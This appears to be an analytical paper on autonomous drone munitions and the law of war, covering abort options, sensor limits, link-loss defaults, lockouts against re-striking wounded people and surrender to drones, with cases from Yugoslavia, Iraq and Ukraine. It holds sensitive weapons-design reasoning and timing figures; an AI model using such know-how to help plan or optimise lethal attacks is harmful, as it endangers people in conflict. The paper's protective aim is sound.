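A wave-off is the best choice if the drone has enough battery. The turn moves it about 11 metres sideways, enough to miss a man as long as the warhead does not explode. If the drone breaks off by mistake, the military loses only a minute of flight. But the drone stays armed above a man who has surrendered, and someone may shoot it down over him. Designers also have to make sure it does not select him again on its next pass.

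Gliding bombs and drones with nearly empty batteries cannot climb away, so they have to be steered to one side. This takes longer than climbing because the weapon has to get far enough from the soldier for its explosion to spare him. With an operator in control, a 50-metre shift would need to start about 215 metres away, so it would come too late in the running example. The new impact point also has to be clear of people. A drone that picks a nearby hollow because it detects nobody there may kill wounded men who have crawled into it. Choosing the spot before the attack and checking it again on the way in is safer, but it requires watching two places at once.

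Self-destruction leaves no intact warhead behind, but it sprays fragments over everyone below. This makes it a reasonable way to break off an attack at several hundred metres, but a bad one above a crowded trench. The 30-metre danger radius is a convenient assumption, since a few fragments usually fly much further.

Disarming can be done later than any other way of breaking off an attack, but a disarmed drone can still kill. A 5-kilogram drone flying at 25 metres a second hits as hard as if it had been dropped from 32 metres. The weapon should therefore turn away and disarm at the same time, so that the soldier can survive if only one of the two works.

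Disarming the warhead also leaves explosive on the ground beside a man trying to surrender, and his captors have to walk past it to reach him. They can't tell from a distance whether the warhead is safe. Letting the drone's software re-arm the fuze is useful after the drone breaks off an attack, but this should be impossible once the drone has landed.

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons that users cannot stop to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a separate self-deactivation feature as a backup so that they no longer work once they have served their purpose. If each mechanism failed independently 5 times in 100, a thousand aborted attacks would leave about 50 weapons live if they had one mechanism and 2 or 3 if they had both. The failures would probably not be fully independent, since one hard landing can damage both mechanisms. Neither mechanism protects someone who surrenders five seconds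 before impact unless something triggers it at that moment.

### Attacks that crews broke off, or could not

Aborting after launch is an established practice. Quéguiner gives an example of what precision laser-guided weapons allow, which NATO described at a briefing on 18 April 1999. A pilot had launched a weapon at a Yugoslav radar when he noticed a church nearby, so he steered the weapon off the target and let it explode in some woods. Such a weapon homes in on a spot of laser light, and a crew can redirect it by moving the spot. The account is NATO's own and reached Quéguiner through another author, and it involves a church, which was easy to see and did not move.

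Six days before that briefing, a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia as a passenger train crossed it. At least 12 civilians reportedly died, according to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*. The report also quotes NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, who said that the pilot had launched from several miles away and saw the train "with less than a second to go", too late to divert the bomb.

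If the bomb was travelling at about 300 metres a second, it was less than 300 metres from the bridge at that point. With the delays assumed above, even an instant decision by software would have come too late. Only an earlier view of the track leading to the bridge would have helped.

Clark's account is disputed. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet, relayed a report in the German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau that NATO had used falsified video to justify the strike. If the footage ran at three times its true speed, for example, the crew would have had three seconds for every second shown on screen. The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, by a committee that reviewed the bombing for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, found that the crew had targeted the bridge and failed, over a very short period, to recognise that the train was arriving. The case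 is good evidence that a crew can miss something as large as a train, but the dispute over the video makes it hard to tell exactly how much time a crew needs.

Some loitering munitions come with a standard abort function. AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, advertises a "wave-off" feature for its Switchblade, a small munition that an operator guides by video. The operator can break off the attack and either return the munition to circling or send it to another target. This shows that a weapon small enough for a soldier to carry can have a wave-off, but not how often operators use it in time.

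Air-defence systems are a weaker precedent. CNAS notes that the Patriot and Aegis systems can quickly revert from automatic operation to human control, and the ICRC says that crews of ships' close-in guns can cancel or suspend an attack. But a gun crew can stop only the next burst, because it cannot recall shells already in the air. A one-way drone attacks only once, so the abort has to work on the drone itself.

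CNAS argues that requiring humans to be able to deactivate every weapon in real time is "neither realistic nor desirable". The CBU-105 releases 40 submunitions seconds before they strike, and supervising them would take 40 operators. CNAS also warns that under such a requirement, commanders might turn to unguided weapons that cause more harm.

The staffing argument does not apply to on-board checks, since software can run on every drone in a swarm. It does show that some weapons are too fast and too simple to abort an attack, which is a reason to use them only against vehicles. The warning about unguided weapons is more serious. Armies may lawfully fire artillery at a trench, and a shell cannot change course to spare anyone. If an abort requirement made drones so expensive or unreliable that armies shelled the trench instead, fewer surrendering soldiers might survive. But for a drone that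 already has a camera, a processor and steerable controls, most of the cost of adding an abort is in software and testing.

### What the sensor can see in the last seconds

The drone's view of a target is clearest just before impact, when little time is left to break off the attack. With the camera assumed earlier, a standing man is about 6 pixels high at 500 metres and 60 at 50 metres. At 50 metres, his raised arm, 10 centimetres thick, is about 3 pixels wide.

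The camera's view also narrows as the drone gets closer. At 50 metres, it covers a strip 58 metres wide, or less than 6 metres wide if the operator has left it on tenfold zoom. The narrower strip has room for one man and the rifle at his feet but not for the comrades surrendering beside him. Designers can solve this by having the camera zoom out during the approach.

A steep approach makes it easier for the weapon to recognise people who have collapsed, because a body on the ground shows up better from above, but harder to recognise people surrendering with raised arms. From a drone diving at 60 degrees, a raised arm looks half its real length, and from directly overhead the hand hides almost all of it. Many drones attack steeply to get over the edge of a trench.

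Blur can hide the arm in the image altogether. If wind and steering corrections turn the camera at 30 degrees a second, an exposure of one hundredth of a second smears the image across about 10 pixels, three times the width of the arm. At dusk the camera might need an exposure four times as long, which would increase the smear to 38 pixels. A stabilised mount reduces the blur but adds weight and cost to a drone that flies only once.

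Thermal cameras work in darkness and through some kinds of smoke, but cheap ones have fewer pixels. One with an image 640 pixels wide and the same field of view would show the man 20 pixels high at 50 metres and his arm about one pixel wide. It could show a warm body lying in the trench, but not whether the man was wounded or hiding, or even alive, since a body stays warm for some time after death.

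The ICRC says that users must understand before an attack how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures would affect a weapon's sensors. A commander can act on this by permitting attacks on people only in conditions where testers have measured how well the check works. Conditions can still change during the approach. If smoke hides the soldier at 100 metres, the drone has 2 seconds before it reaches its last useful abort distance, and its last clear picture of the soldier becomes more out of date during that time.

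Designers therefore have to set a maximum age for that picture. With a limit of one second, the drone would turn away at 75 metres unless the smoke cleared. This protects a man who surrenders inside the smoke, but it also lets soldiers who are still fighting stop a drone with a smoke grenade. A longer limit would stop fewer lawful attacks, but the drone would miss more surrenders.

### What the weapon does when the link fails

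Designers must decide in advance whether the drone will continue, loiter or abort if jamming cuts the link after an operator has approved the attack.

Continuing an attack after the link fails endangers anyone who surrenders or is wounded in the meantime, as well as people who come near the target later, such as a medic. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which CNAS quotes, barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting targets that no operator had selected. A drone therefore could not look for a new target by itself, but it could still finish an attack on a man who had surrendered after an operator approved the attack.

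Loitering gives the operator more time to decide whether to attack. The drone should fly back to the last place where it had a signal and request confirmation again, because the link is unlikely to return while it circles over the jammer. The operator then gets a fresh look at the soldier, but the drone uses more battery power and is more likely to be shot down. Loitering always needs a second default, because the drone has to abort when the battery runs low.

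Aborting protects the person under attack but endangers friendly troops who were counting on the strike. If drones abort whenever they lose their link, the enemy also has an easy way to stop attacks by jamming, which protects soldiers who are still firing as well as those who have given up. Suppose jamming cuts the link after approval in 600 of every 1,000 attacks. If all those drones abort, the military needs two and a half times as many drones to complete the same number of attacks.

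An on-board check makes the choice less stark. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people in those 600 attacks surrender after the link fails, early enough for the drone to turn away. Suppose also that the software detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly identifies 5 per cent of the others as surrendering.

| Default when the link fails | Surrendering soldiers attacked | Lawful attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
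| Continue | 12 | 0 |
| Abort | 0 | 588 |
| Continue unless the software detects surrender | about 1 | 29 |

The last option is a reasonable compromise for people who raise their hands, but it is much worse for people who are unconscious. If the 12 soldiers had collapsed and the software recognised only 30 per cent of unconscious people, the drone would attack about 8 of them. A military could therefore use this option where its software has tested well, and abort by default where many people are likely to be wounded, such as in a trench that artillery has just shelled.

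The drone also needs a rule for when to treat a link as lost, because radio signals often drop out for a moment and a drone that aborted at every gap would rarely complete an attack. If it waits 3 seconds before treating the link as lost and then takes 1.5 seconds to turn, it needs 113 metres to break off. A drone that loses its signal closer than that will hit its target before the default takes effect, so only the on-board check protects the soldier over the last hundred metres or so.

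Where jamming stops most attacks, a unit under fire will probably turn off its drones' default abort setting if it can. Designers could lock the setting, but a military that cannot get its drones past a jammer may buy a model without the lock.

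## Preventing further strikes on a person already wounded

A drone may hit a soldier without killing him. He may then be unable to lift a rifle, but he still matches the target profile. The drone destroyed itself in the attack and cannot report that it wounded him, so a second drone may treat him as a new target.

An invented example shows how much a first strike changes the odds that the next one will hit a wounded person. Small warheads explode beside 100 soldiers, killing 30 and leaving 40 alive but unable to defend themselves. The other 30 can still fight. A second drone's software recognises 30 per cent of the people lying still, dead or alive, as out of action, and wrongly classes 10 per cent of those able to fight the same way. The drone attacks everyone else.

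| Condition after the first strike | Soldiers | Attacked again |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 30 | 21 |
| Alive but incapacitated | 40 | 28 |
| Able to fight | 30 | 27 |

Only 27 of the 76 second strikes hit someone who could still fight. About half of the living people attacked were hors de combat, ten times the 5 per cent threshold for holding fire in the earlier example. A detector that works tolerably well on unwounded soldiers is therefore unreliable for deciding whom a drone may strike again.

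### When the law allows a second strike

A wounded soldier who keeps firing remains a lawful target, and so does one who uses his radio to direct mortars.

Article 41 forbids striking a wounded person again if his wounds have left him unable to defend himself and he does nothing hostile. More rules apply once he is in enemy hands. A report on Ukrainian prisoners for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) notes that the First Geneva Convention forbids murdering wounded people in the enemy's power, and that the Rome Statute treats such a killing as a war crime.

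Article 41 also withdraws protection from anyone who tries to escape, which could be read to include a wounded person who crawls away. But if crawling towards a medic counted as escape, few conscious casualties would have any protection. The word "escape" also fits a prisoner much better than someone who has not been captured.

His condition may also be unclear. He might be lying still beside a rifle because he is stunned or dying, or because he is waiting for a target. Doubt alone does not protect him, so the question is again whether the attacker should have recognised his condition in the circumstances, which now include an explosion that the attacker caused. A force that has just detonated a warhead next to a man has good reason to suspect that he is badly hurt, and that reason seems to hold even if a different drone makes the next strike.

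Articles 8 and 41 of the Protocol do not cover exactly the same wounded people. Article 8 defines the wounded as people who need medical care and refrain from hostile acts, and Article 10 requires all parties to respect and protect them. A soldier with a broken arm who could still fire a pistol but does not try might meet the Article 8 definition without being incapacitated under Article 41. A cautious force would treat him as protected.

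The protection of wounded people does not forbid firing more than once. Infantrymen fire in bursts, and two drones that hit the same man a second apart are comparable to a burst, since nobody could assess him in between. If the strikes are 40 seconds apart, there is time to assess him. Sending another drone because the first one left a survivor, whatever his condition, would come close to fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors, which Article 40 of Additional Protocol I prohibits.

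### Strikes on wounded people and rescuers in Ukraine

The best-documented cases come from Ukraine, and human pilots carried them out. They are not evidence of how autonomous weapons behave.

*They are hunting us* (2025), by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, examined Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson Province. The commission interviewed 91 people and matched 124 videos to real locations. A woman in the village of Veletenske, wounded by shelling in October 2024, said a drone hit the first ambulance that came for her. When a second ambulance arrived, a drone dropped one explosive near her and another on the vehicle, and the driver burned to death inside. In Stanislav the following month, a drone injured a man on a moped. While he was receiving first aid, a drone dropped two explosives on the ambulance. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group dates what is probably the same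 attack to 13 November.

The commission also spoke to a 23-year-old woman whom a drone had wounded as she cycled towards the centre of Kherson. A Russian Telegram channel posted the video with a comment that she was "for now" severely injured and that rescuers were not being allowed to reach her. Human Rights Watch, which verified two videos from the drone, describes what appears to be the same attack in *Hunted From Above* (2025).

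The commission concluded that the pilots, who watched these attacks live through the drones' cameras, had intended to hit civilians. In its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (October 2025), the commission found the same practice along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro River. The head of one ambulance service said that a repaired ambulance lasted 12 days before a drone or shell damaged it again.

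Russia does not recognise the commission and left 35 of its written requests unanswered. It has denied deliberately targeting civilians, according to Defense News' *Russian drone strikes in Ukraine are war crimes, UN commission says* (2025). The commission also looked into Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians but could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and got no answers from Russia.

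Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN human rights monitors cited in UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Russian attacks in Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 per cent of these casualties. The rest occurred in Russian-occupied territory, where drones also struck clearly marked ambulances.

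Reports of such attacks continued in 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 4, injure 95 across Ukraine* (2026) reports that on 25 August a piloted drone hit an armoured ambulance in Kramatorsk, where rescuers were working at an apartment block Russia had already struck. Boston 25 News' *Russia targets emergency crews at the site of a deadly strike* describes a drone attack on crews searching a bombed former school in Komyshuvakha. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Both accounts come from Ukraine's emergency service, so they carry less weight than the cases the UN investigated.

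There is much less verified evidence about wounded soldiers. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* reproduces pictures that it describes as showing drones about to drop explosives on wounded soldiers, but a single frame rarely shows whether a soldier can still fight. The UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026) counts 96 Ukrainian prisoners and other soldiers hors de combat whom Russian forces have executed since February 2022. That figure is not a count of drone strikes, and in the case the report describes in most detail, an officer shot a prisoner.

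Drones sometimes play a part in killings by ground troops. Human Rights Watch analysed Russian drone footage in which a voice orders soldiers to kill a wounded Ukrainian and take no prisoners. A soldier then throws a grenade into the dugout the man had crawled into. A safeguard that blocked only the drone's weapon would not have saved him, because the drone supplied the video and a soldier killed him.

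The attacks on ambulances also show a limit of human control. A pilot with a clear live picture can still choose to hit a wounded person, and requiring that pilot's approval would not prevent the strike. The controls described below can prevent mistakes by a force that wants to obey the law, but not deliberate attacks on the wounded.

### Lockouts, shared records and pauses

After a strike, a lockout stops the weapon from selecting the same person again until a human lifts the lockout. It works like the hold-fire default, except that the strike triggers it. Because the software does not have to recognise a wound, the lockout protects an unconscious person far more dependably than any detector that has to interpret posture.

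A drone that drops explosives and flies on can store the lockout in its own memory, but a one-way drone has to pass the information on before it explodes. At 100 metres, 4 seconds before impact, the example drone could send the target's position, the time and a small picture to the other drones and to the operator. If it breaks off the attack, it sends a cancellation. If nothing more arrives, the other drones should assume that the drone hit the target, although someone may have shot it down.

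Sharing the record of these messages takes little radio capacity. A position and a time fit into a few dozen bytes, which a drone can repeat many times in 4 seconds, while live video needs a continuous stream. In open air, a signal from a drone 1 kilometre away also arrives 400 times as strong as one sent at the same power by an operator 20 kilometres away.

Militaries already coordinate drones centrally. According to the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, the commander of Russia's forces along the Dnipro described a control system that lets them use drones under one plan and track their use. This makes a shared record of wounded people look feasible, though there is no sign that the Russian system keeps one.

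The next step is a pause to assess the man's condition, because smoke and dust may hide him for the first few seconds, and someone who is only stunned may start moving again. Another drone can watch from a distance during the pause. Russian units have often used observer drones to film burning houses after a strike, so a second camera over the target is not unusual. Like a hold, the pause should not end automatically.

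After the first strike, a human decides whether to attack again. The first approval should cover only one strike, and the request for another should include images from before and after the first, with the time of the strike marked. Without them, the operator may mistake a wounded man for a soldier lying in a firing position. Ideally, a different person should make the second decision, because whoever approved the first strike may consider the attack unfinished while the target is alive. These requests add to operators' workload, but they are needed only for people the force has already hit.

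### Four drones over one trench

Four of the example drones are sent to the same stretch of trench and fly at 25 metres a second. The first hits a soldier, breaks his leg and leaves him barely conscious. The other three are due to arrive 40, 80 and 120 seconds later.

With no shared record, the second drone's camera detects the wounded man from 500 metres away, 20 seconds after the first strike. He is warm and man-sized and matches the profile. If he lies completely still, the hold-fire software may stop the attack, but in this example it recognises only 30 per cent of such people. If it fails to recognise him, the drone hits him 40 seconds after the first strike. If it recognises him, the third and fourth drones still have to make the same check. The chance that at least one of the three attacks him is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent, if their errors are independent. The chance is 70 per cent if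 all three always make the same error because he lies in the same position throughout. Unless their errors all coincide, each additional drone increases the risk to him.

With a shared record, the second drone already has the wounded man's position when its camera picks him up. It circles at 500 metres and sends the operator a request to attack. The operator sees a man on his back with his rifle out of reach and refuses after 15 seconds. The refusal goes to all the drones, so the third and fourth do not attack him either. If he had been firing, the operator would have approved the attack, and the check would have delayed the second strike from 40 to 55 seconds after the first.

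Suppose that he crawls away at half a metre a second. The record contains the spot where the first drone hit him, with a 10-metre margin for navigation errors, but no camera followed him after that drone exploded. After 28 seconds he is 14 metres from the spot, outside the margin, and the second drone is 300 metres away. Its software finds no matching entry and treats him as a new target. The trigger for people who lie still does not apply because he is moving. The second drone kills him at 40 seconds, even though the record was accurate when the first drone sent it.

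The protected circle therefore has to grow. If its radius starts at 10 metres and grows by half a metre a second, it reaches 30 metres when the second drone arrives and 70 metres when the fourth does. Until an operator has found the wounded man, drones need a human's approval to strike anyone inside the circle. If soldiers stand 10 metres apart, the 30-metre circle covers up to seven positions along the trench, so the operator may have to look at several unhurt men. After ten minutes the radius would be 310 metres, too large to help find one person, so someone has to locate him in the first minute or two.

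Some wounded people move much faster than this. The cyclist in Kherson kept riding towards an underpass after the explosion, according to Human Rights Watch. At an assumed 4 metres a second, she would have left the growing circle in about 3 seconds. Comrades can also drag a casualty away or put him in a vehicle. If the force can spare a drone to keep watching him after the strike, that is a better solution than a larger circle.

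### People who come to help

A lockout that covers only the wounded man does not protect the people who help him. The Geneva Conventions protect medical personnel unless they commit acts harmful to the enemy. An ordinary soldier who applies a tourniquet usually does not have that protection, so the law may allow an attack on him even though it forbids one on the wounded man. A warhead aimed at the helper would probably hit both. Although the law does not require it for ordinary soldiers, the lockout should therefore cover anyone kneeling beside, carrying or dragging a person a drone has struck, unless the helper starts fighting.

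Help also takes much longer to arrive than the next drone. A wounded man from Antonivka, near Kherson, told the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine that he had walked for about two hours to reach an ambulance. A five-minute lockout would expire before most rescuers arrived, so they would be working under drones that were free to attack.

Another option is to mark rescuers more clearly. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* proposes emblems that several kinds of sensor can detect. These could prevent mistakes by autonomous weapons programmed to recognize them. But Russian pilots in Ukraine hit vehicles with visible markings, and Telegram channels warned emergency crews that they would become a priority target. The new emblems would make ambulances easier for such pilots to find.

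Even a drone that a lockout stops from striking a wounded person again can prevent a rescue, because medics cannot tell what it will do. In September 2024 a drone wounded a couple walking home in the village of Poniativka. The widow told the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine that her husband bled to death while the danger from drones delayed the ambulance. OHCHR also reports that drone attacks and other fighting kept ambulances from reaching civilians in several front-line regions. Drones would have to visibly leave the area and stay away long enough for the wounded to be evacuated safely.

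### Wounded fighters, confused tracks and lost links

Soldiers will object that a wounded enemy can still kill, and 30 of the 70 survivors in the invented example can. Attacking all the survivors again would wrongly hit 40 people, while sparing them all would spare 30 lawful targets. Let *W* again be the harm from a wrongful engagement and *F* the harm from a false hold. Even if nobody ever lifts the lockout, it is worth having when 40 × *W* is greater than 30 × *F*, which is true unless sparing a fighter is at least a third worse than killing a protected person.

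A weaker warhead changes this result. If it incapacitated only 10 of the 70 survivors, holding fire would be the better choice only if a wrongful engagement counted more than six times as much as a false hold. That is well below the ratio of 19 used earlier. Human review also reduces the number of false holds by letting drones attack survivors who are plainly still fighting.

The objection is strongest when the wounded man is shooting at friendly troops and 15 seconds matter. Letting any gunfire lift the lockout automatically would be risky, because a drone's camera may not show who fired, and the shots could come from an unhurt man 5 metres away. A reasonable compromise is to let the drone attack without a new approval only if its camera clearly shows the wounded man himself firing. The troops he is firing at can shoot back in any case.

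Protecting a wounded person is harder when the software confuses his track with someone else's. If three men change places under smoke, the software may attach the lockout to an unhurt soldier and leave the wounded one exposed. Locking out all three until an operator has looked avoids exposing the wounded man, which is the worse error. But it also gives fighters a reason to stay close to casualties, which would put the casualties in more danger once the operator approved an attack on the men around them.

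An enemy might also send false messages reporting strikes along the whole trench, so that no drone could attack anyone there. Encrypting messages and verifying the sender make this difficult, though a captured drone could contain the keys. The force that keeps the record could also abuse it, using the list of places where wounded men are lying to find and kill them. The attacks on ambulances show that this is a realistic concern.

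Shared records also depend on radio links that jamming can cut. If a drone has received no update for, say, 10 seconds, its records may not show that another drone has already struck the person in front of it. The drone could then be required to get a human's approval before attacking, but the same jamming may make that impossible, and it would have to turn back. Drones connected by optical fibre avoid this problem because a computer at the pilots' station can combine their records without a radio link to the drones.

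Where no link is likely to work, commanders can give each one-way drone its own section of trench before launch. If four drones had 100 metres each, no two would attack the same man while he stayed in one section, and they would not need to exchange messages. The force could not then send all four against the enemy's strongest point. A casualty might crawl from one section into the next, so neither drone could be allowed to attack within a strip, perhaps 30 metres wide, along their shared border. Three such strips would leave 310 of the 400 metres open to attack.

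## Alerting nearby forces and taking a surrendering person into custody

When a drone breaks off its attack, the surrendering soldier is safe only from that drone. Mortar crews, other drones and his own comrades may still fire at him, and he doesn't know where to go. Soldiers have reportedly surrendered to drones and robots since 1991, but human operators controlled the machines in those cases. The cases therefore show how a surrender to a machine can work, but they aren't evidence that an autonomous weapon could manage one.

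### From the first alert to the search

Once the software or an operator has detected the surrender, the drone sends the man's position, the time, a picture and his direction of movement to every drone and gun crew within reach, with an instruction to hold fire around him. Other drones can apply the hold automatically, but a person has to tell mortar crews, and nobody can recall bombs already in the air. The operator should therefore leave the man under cover until the crews confirm that they have stopped firing.

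A second message is a request for a particular human unit to collect him. It should include how many people are surrendering, whether any are wounded and what weapons are in view. The unit also needs pictures because its soldiers must judge whether the surrender is genuine before they expose themselves.

The man then needs a sign that someone has accepted his surrender. If he thinks the drone is about to attack again, he may run or reach for his rifle, and he could lose his protection if he does either. A one-way attack drone is a poor way to reassure him, so a reconnaissance drone should take over as soon as possible.

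Jasutis and colleagues say troops should tell a surrendering person to put down his weapons and approach slowly. The troops should keep their guns on him but fire only in response to a hostile act. They should then restrain him and search him for hidden weapons and documents. Jasutis and colleagues advise against blindfolds, because a prisoner who cannot see may expect an execution and start to fight. A medic should treat any wounds as soon as it is safe, and the unit should then record the prisoner's details and send him to the rear.

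Drones cannot search or bandage anyone, but a ground robot can take the place of soldiers during the most dangerous minutes of a surrender. Its operator can make people take off their equipment and lie down before any captor comes within range of a hidden grenade. In Mosul in 2017, ISIS fighters pretended to surrender to Iraqi forces so they could carry out a mass suicide attack. An army that risks only a robot at this stage has less reason to shoot the next people who try to surrender.

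Armed robots make poor guards, however. According to Jasutis and colleagues, captors may use only the force needed to stop a prisoner from escaping. Soldiers can often grab him, but the operator of a robot that carries only a machine gun has few options besides warning him or shooting him.

### Surrendering to an aircraft

During the 1991 Gulf War, the US battleship *Missouri* shelled Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, using a small propeller-driven drone called the Pioneer to correct its aim. According to *Pioneer plots a course to the Smithsonian*, by the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, a second battleship, the *Wisconsin*, then flew its own Pioneer low over the island so that the defenders would hear it. Expecting more shells, the Iraqis waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets to surrender. We Are The Mighty's *This was the first time in history that humans surrendered*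 dates the shelling to 27 February. Jasutis and colleagues attribute the surrender to the *Missouri*'s drone instead, and say that coalition troops landed and took the Iraqis prisoner.

A U.S. Navy fact file says the surrender happened and adds that people tried to signal to every unit flying Pioneers, possibly to give up. *Drone of the Day* says the story is "completely debunked" in *Unmanned*, a book by the same author, but gives no evidence itself. Since the detailed accounts come from the Navy or closely follow its version, the evidence for the surrender is weaker than the story's fame suggests.

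On 22 February 2007, the crew of a US Apache helicopter near Baghdad attacked men they had linked to a mortar attack. The men climbed into a dump truck, the crew fired, and the men came out wanting to surrender. The crew radioed for advice, and a lawyer answered that "they can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", according to a leaked military log quoted in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011). The crew then killed the men.

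Common Dreams (2010) quotes a fuller version of the log, in which the men got back into the truck and drove north before the crew received permission to fire. Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar, called the lawyer's reasoning "dogmatic and wrong", but he also criticised the men's conduct if they did drive off (University of Oxford, *Professor Sir Adam Roberts comments on legality of armed forces killing*). The attack might have been lawful, because men who drive away have arguably stopped surrendering.

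The lawyer's rule goes much further and, like the broad reading of the US feasibility condition, would leave people facing drones with no way to surrender. Channel 4 News found other logs from the same war in which fighters surrendered to aircraft, so US forces did not apply the rule consistently.

Some ethicists also hold that a person can surrender only if a unit is present to take control of them. Sparrow points out that this view would remove the need for autonomous weapons to recognise surrender, but would arguably also make them unethical in a wide range of roles. He rejects the idea that weapons need not recognise surrender if they cannot take prisoners.

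### Ukraine's published instructions

In November 2022 the Ukrainian military released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon and followed a drone to troops of the 54th Mechanized Brigade. Nobody had planned this, a spokesperson for Ukraine's prisoner-of-war headquarters said in an interview that the Deccan Herald published, but its success persuaded the military to try it more widely. In December the General Staff issued a video in Russian. Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*, lists the steps:

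1. The soldier contacts "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian project that arranges surrenders, and receives a place and time.
2. He arrives punctually, because the drone can stay in the air only briefly.
3. When he sees the drone, he raises his hands to the sides and up.
4. He follows the drone, which flies at walking pace, to Ukrainian troops.
5. If the battery runs low, the drone returns to base and he waits where he is for the next one.

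Before setting off, the drone moves up and down a few metres, according to Business Insider. Jasutis and colleagues explain that the operator uses this movement to acknowledge the surrender. They stress that people, not artificial intelligence, fly these drones.

Scheduling a surrender solves much of the problem of alerting other forces. Meduza's *Ukraine General Staff posts Russian how-to video for guided surrender* (2022) reports that coordinators give the soldier a time window for the drone's arrival, so Ukrainian commanders can tell their units in advance to hold fire. But the soldier needs a phone, a connection and a way to slip out of his trench, so the procedure does little for someone who decides to surrender when an attack drone is seconds away.

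It is also unclear how many people have used it. Jasutis and colleagues call the initiative a great success, but the figures they cite are for calls and requests. The spokesperson counted more than 4,300 requests for information, a figure nobody could independently verify. When asked how many Russians had surrendered to drones, he said only that it was more than a handful.

### The Bakhmut surrender

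In the best-documented case, on 9 May 2023, drones from Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade were dropping explosives on a trench that held a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin. He threw his rifle aside and raised his crossed arms, according to Fakty's *We are like hamsters in a maze* (2023). A commander told McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych that the crew had been about to kill him (*Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*). DroneXL (2023) reports that the pilots' control centre relayed his plea to a colonel, who ordered, "Try to take him alive."

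The crew dropped a note telling Anitin to surrender and follow a drone. He did so while his own side fired at his back, according to the brigade's account in Ukrinform. At a Ukrainian position he knelt and removed his helmet and flak jacket. Soldiers drove him away in a Humvee, and he later reached a detention facility in the Kharkiv region, as McCluskey and colleagues report.

Business Insider's *A Russian draftee says he surrendered to a Ukrainian drone* (2023) reports that the Wall Street Journal interviewed both Anitin and his captors, so the evidence for this case does not come only from the capturing unit. Anitin was still in detention, which may have affected what he was willing to say. DroneXL places the trench in Kupiansk, while most other accounts place it in or near Bakhmut.

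The operators understood that Anitin was surrendering, although his crossed arms did not match the official gesture in Ukraine's video. Software that recognised only that gesture might have missed his surrender. The crew also needed time to get an order from the colonel and write a note. They had that time because their drone dropped explosives and could fly away, whereas a one-way drone would have needed another drone to take over.

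### Captures with ground robots

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade published video of an attack in the Kharkiv region that it called the first successful assault to use only uncrewed machines. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* relays the brigade's account, in which aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives struck the Russian fortifications. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the survivors held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Aerial drones then guided two men to Ukrainian lines. The Kyiv Independent (2025) also attributes the claims to the brigade and notes that the brigade gave no exact date for the operation.

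Later accounts differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes what appears to be the same operation, but reports 17 prisoners and a robot that broadcast "Surrender or die". The unit's commander told CNN that his side took the position without firing a shot, which is hard to reconcile with the explosive drones in the brigade's own account. Știrile ProTV's *Cu ce va înlocui Ucraina soldații pe câmpul de luptă*, which relays the CNN report, mentions two prisoners. It adds that a pilot controlled the machines from kilometres behind the front, and that the claim to be first is difficult to confirm.

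In January 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid released a video of three Russians surrendering to its Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot with a machine gun. Kohlmaier (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, reports that the robot has AI-supported targeting but a human operator, and that nobody has independently verified the footage. The men, one of them bleeding, came out with raised hands, took off their equipment and lay down. Kohlmaier could not establish what happened to them, but Forsal's *To już nie jest science fiction. Rosjanie poddali się robotowi* states that they obeyed the operator's commands and that an evacuation group took them to the rear.

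Other captures rest on similarly one-sided accounts:

- In July 2025 a Ukrainian unit used a drone with a loudspeaker to call out a wounded Russian, then sheltered him and gave him medical help, according to the unit's account in RBC-Ukraine.
- In June 2026 a Russian drone guided a Ukrainian serviceman to Russian positions, as the state agency reports in RIA Novosti's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026).
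- In July 2026 three Russians near Pokrovsk followed a loudspeaker drone to Ukrainian lines at the end of a two-day operation. 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) relies on the regiment's own video.

In the largest recent claim, Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender during an offensive that made heavy use of remotely controlled robots. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify the number. The video they describe shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners, and their report does not establish that the Russians surrendered to the robots.

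Armies and manufacturers publish these videos because the captures succeeded. They have no reason to release footage of a drone killing a man who was trying to surrender, so the published cases don't show how often such attempts work.

### The time it takes to reach someone

A ground robot 3 kilometres away, moving at 5 kilometres an hour, needs 36 minutes to reach a surrendering man. A drone that can fly for 25 minutes on a full battery cannot watch over him for that long. If it also has to fly 3 kilometres each way at 10 metres a second, the round trip takes 10 minutes and leaves only 15 minutes above him.

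Three drones flying one after another can cover the wait. The second has to take off within 10 minutes of the surrender and the third within 25. If the first drone had already searched for 10 minutes when the man raised his hands, it has 5 minutes left, and the second must take off immediately.

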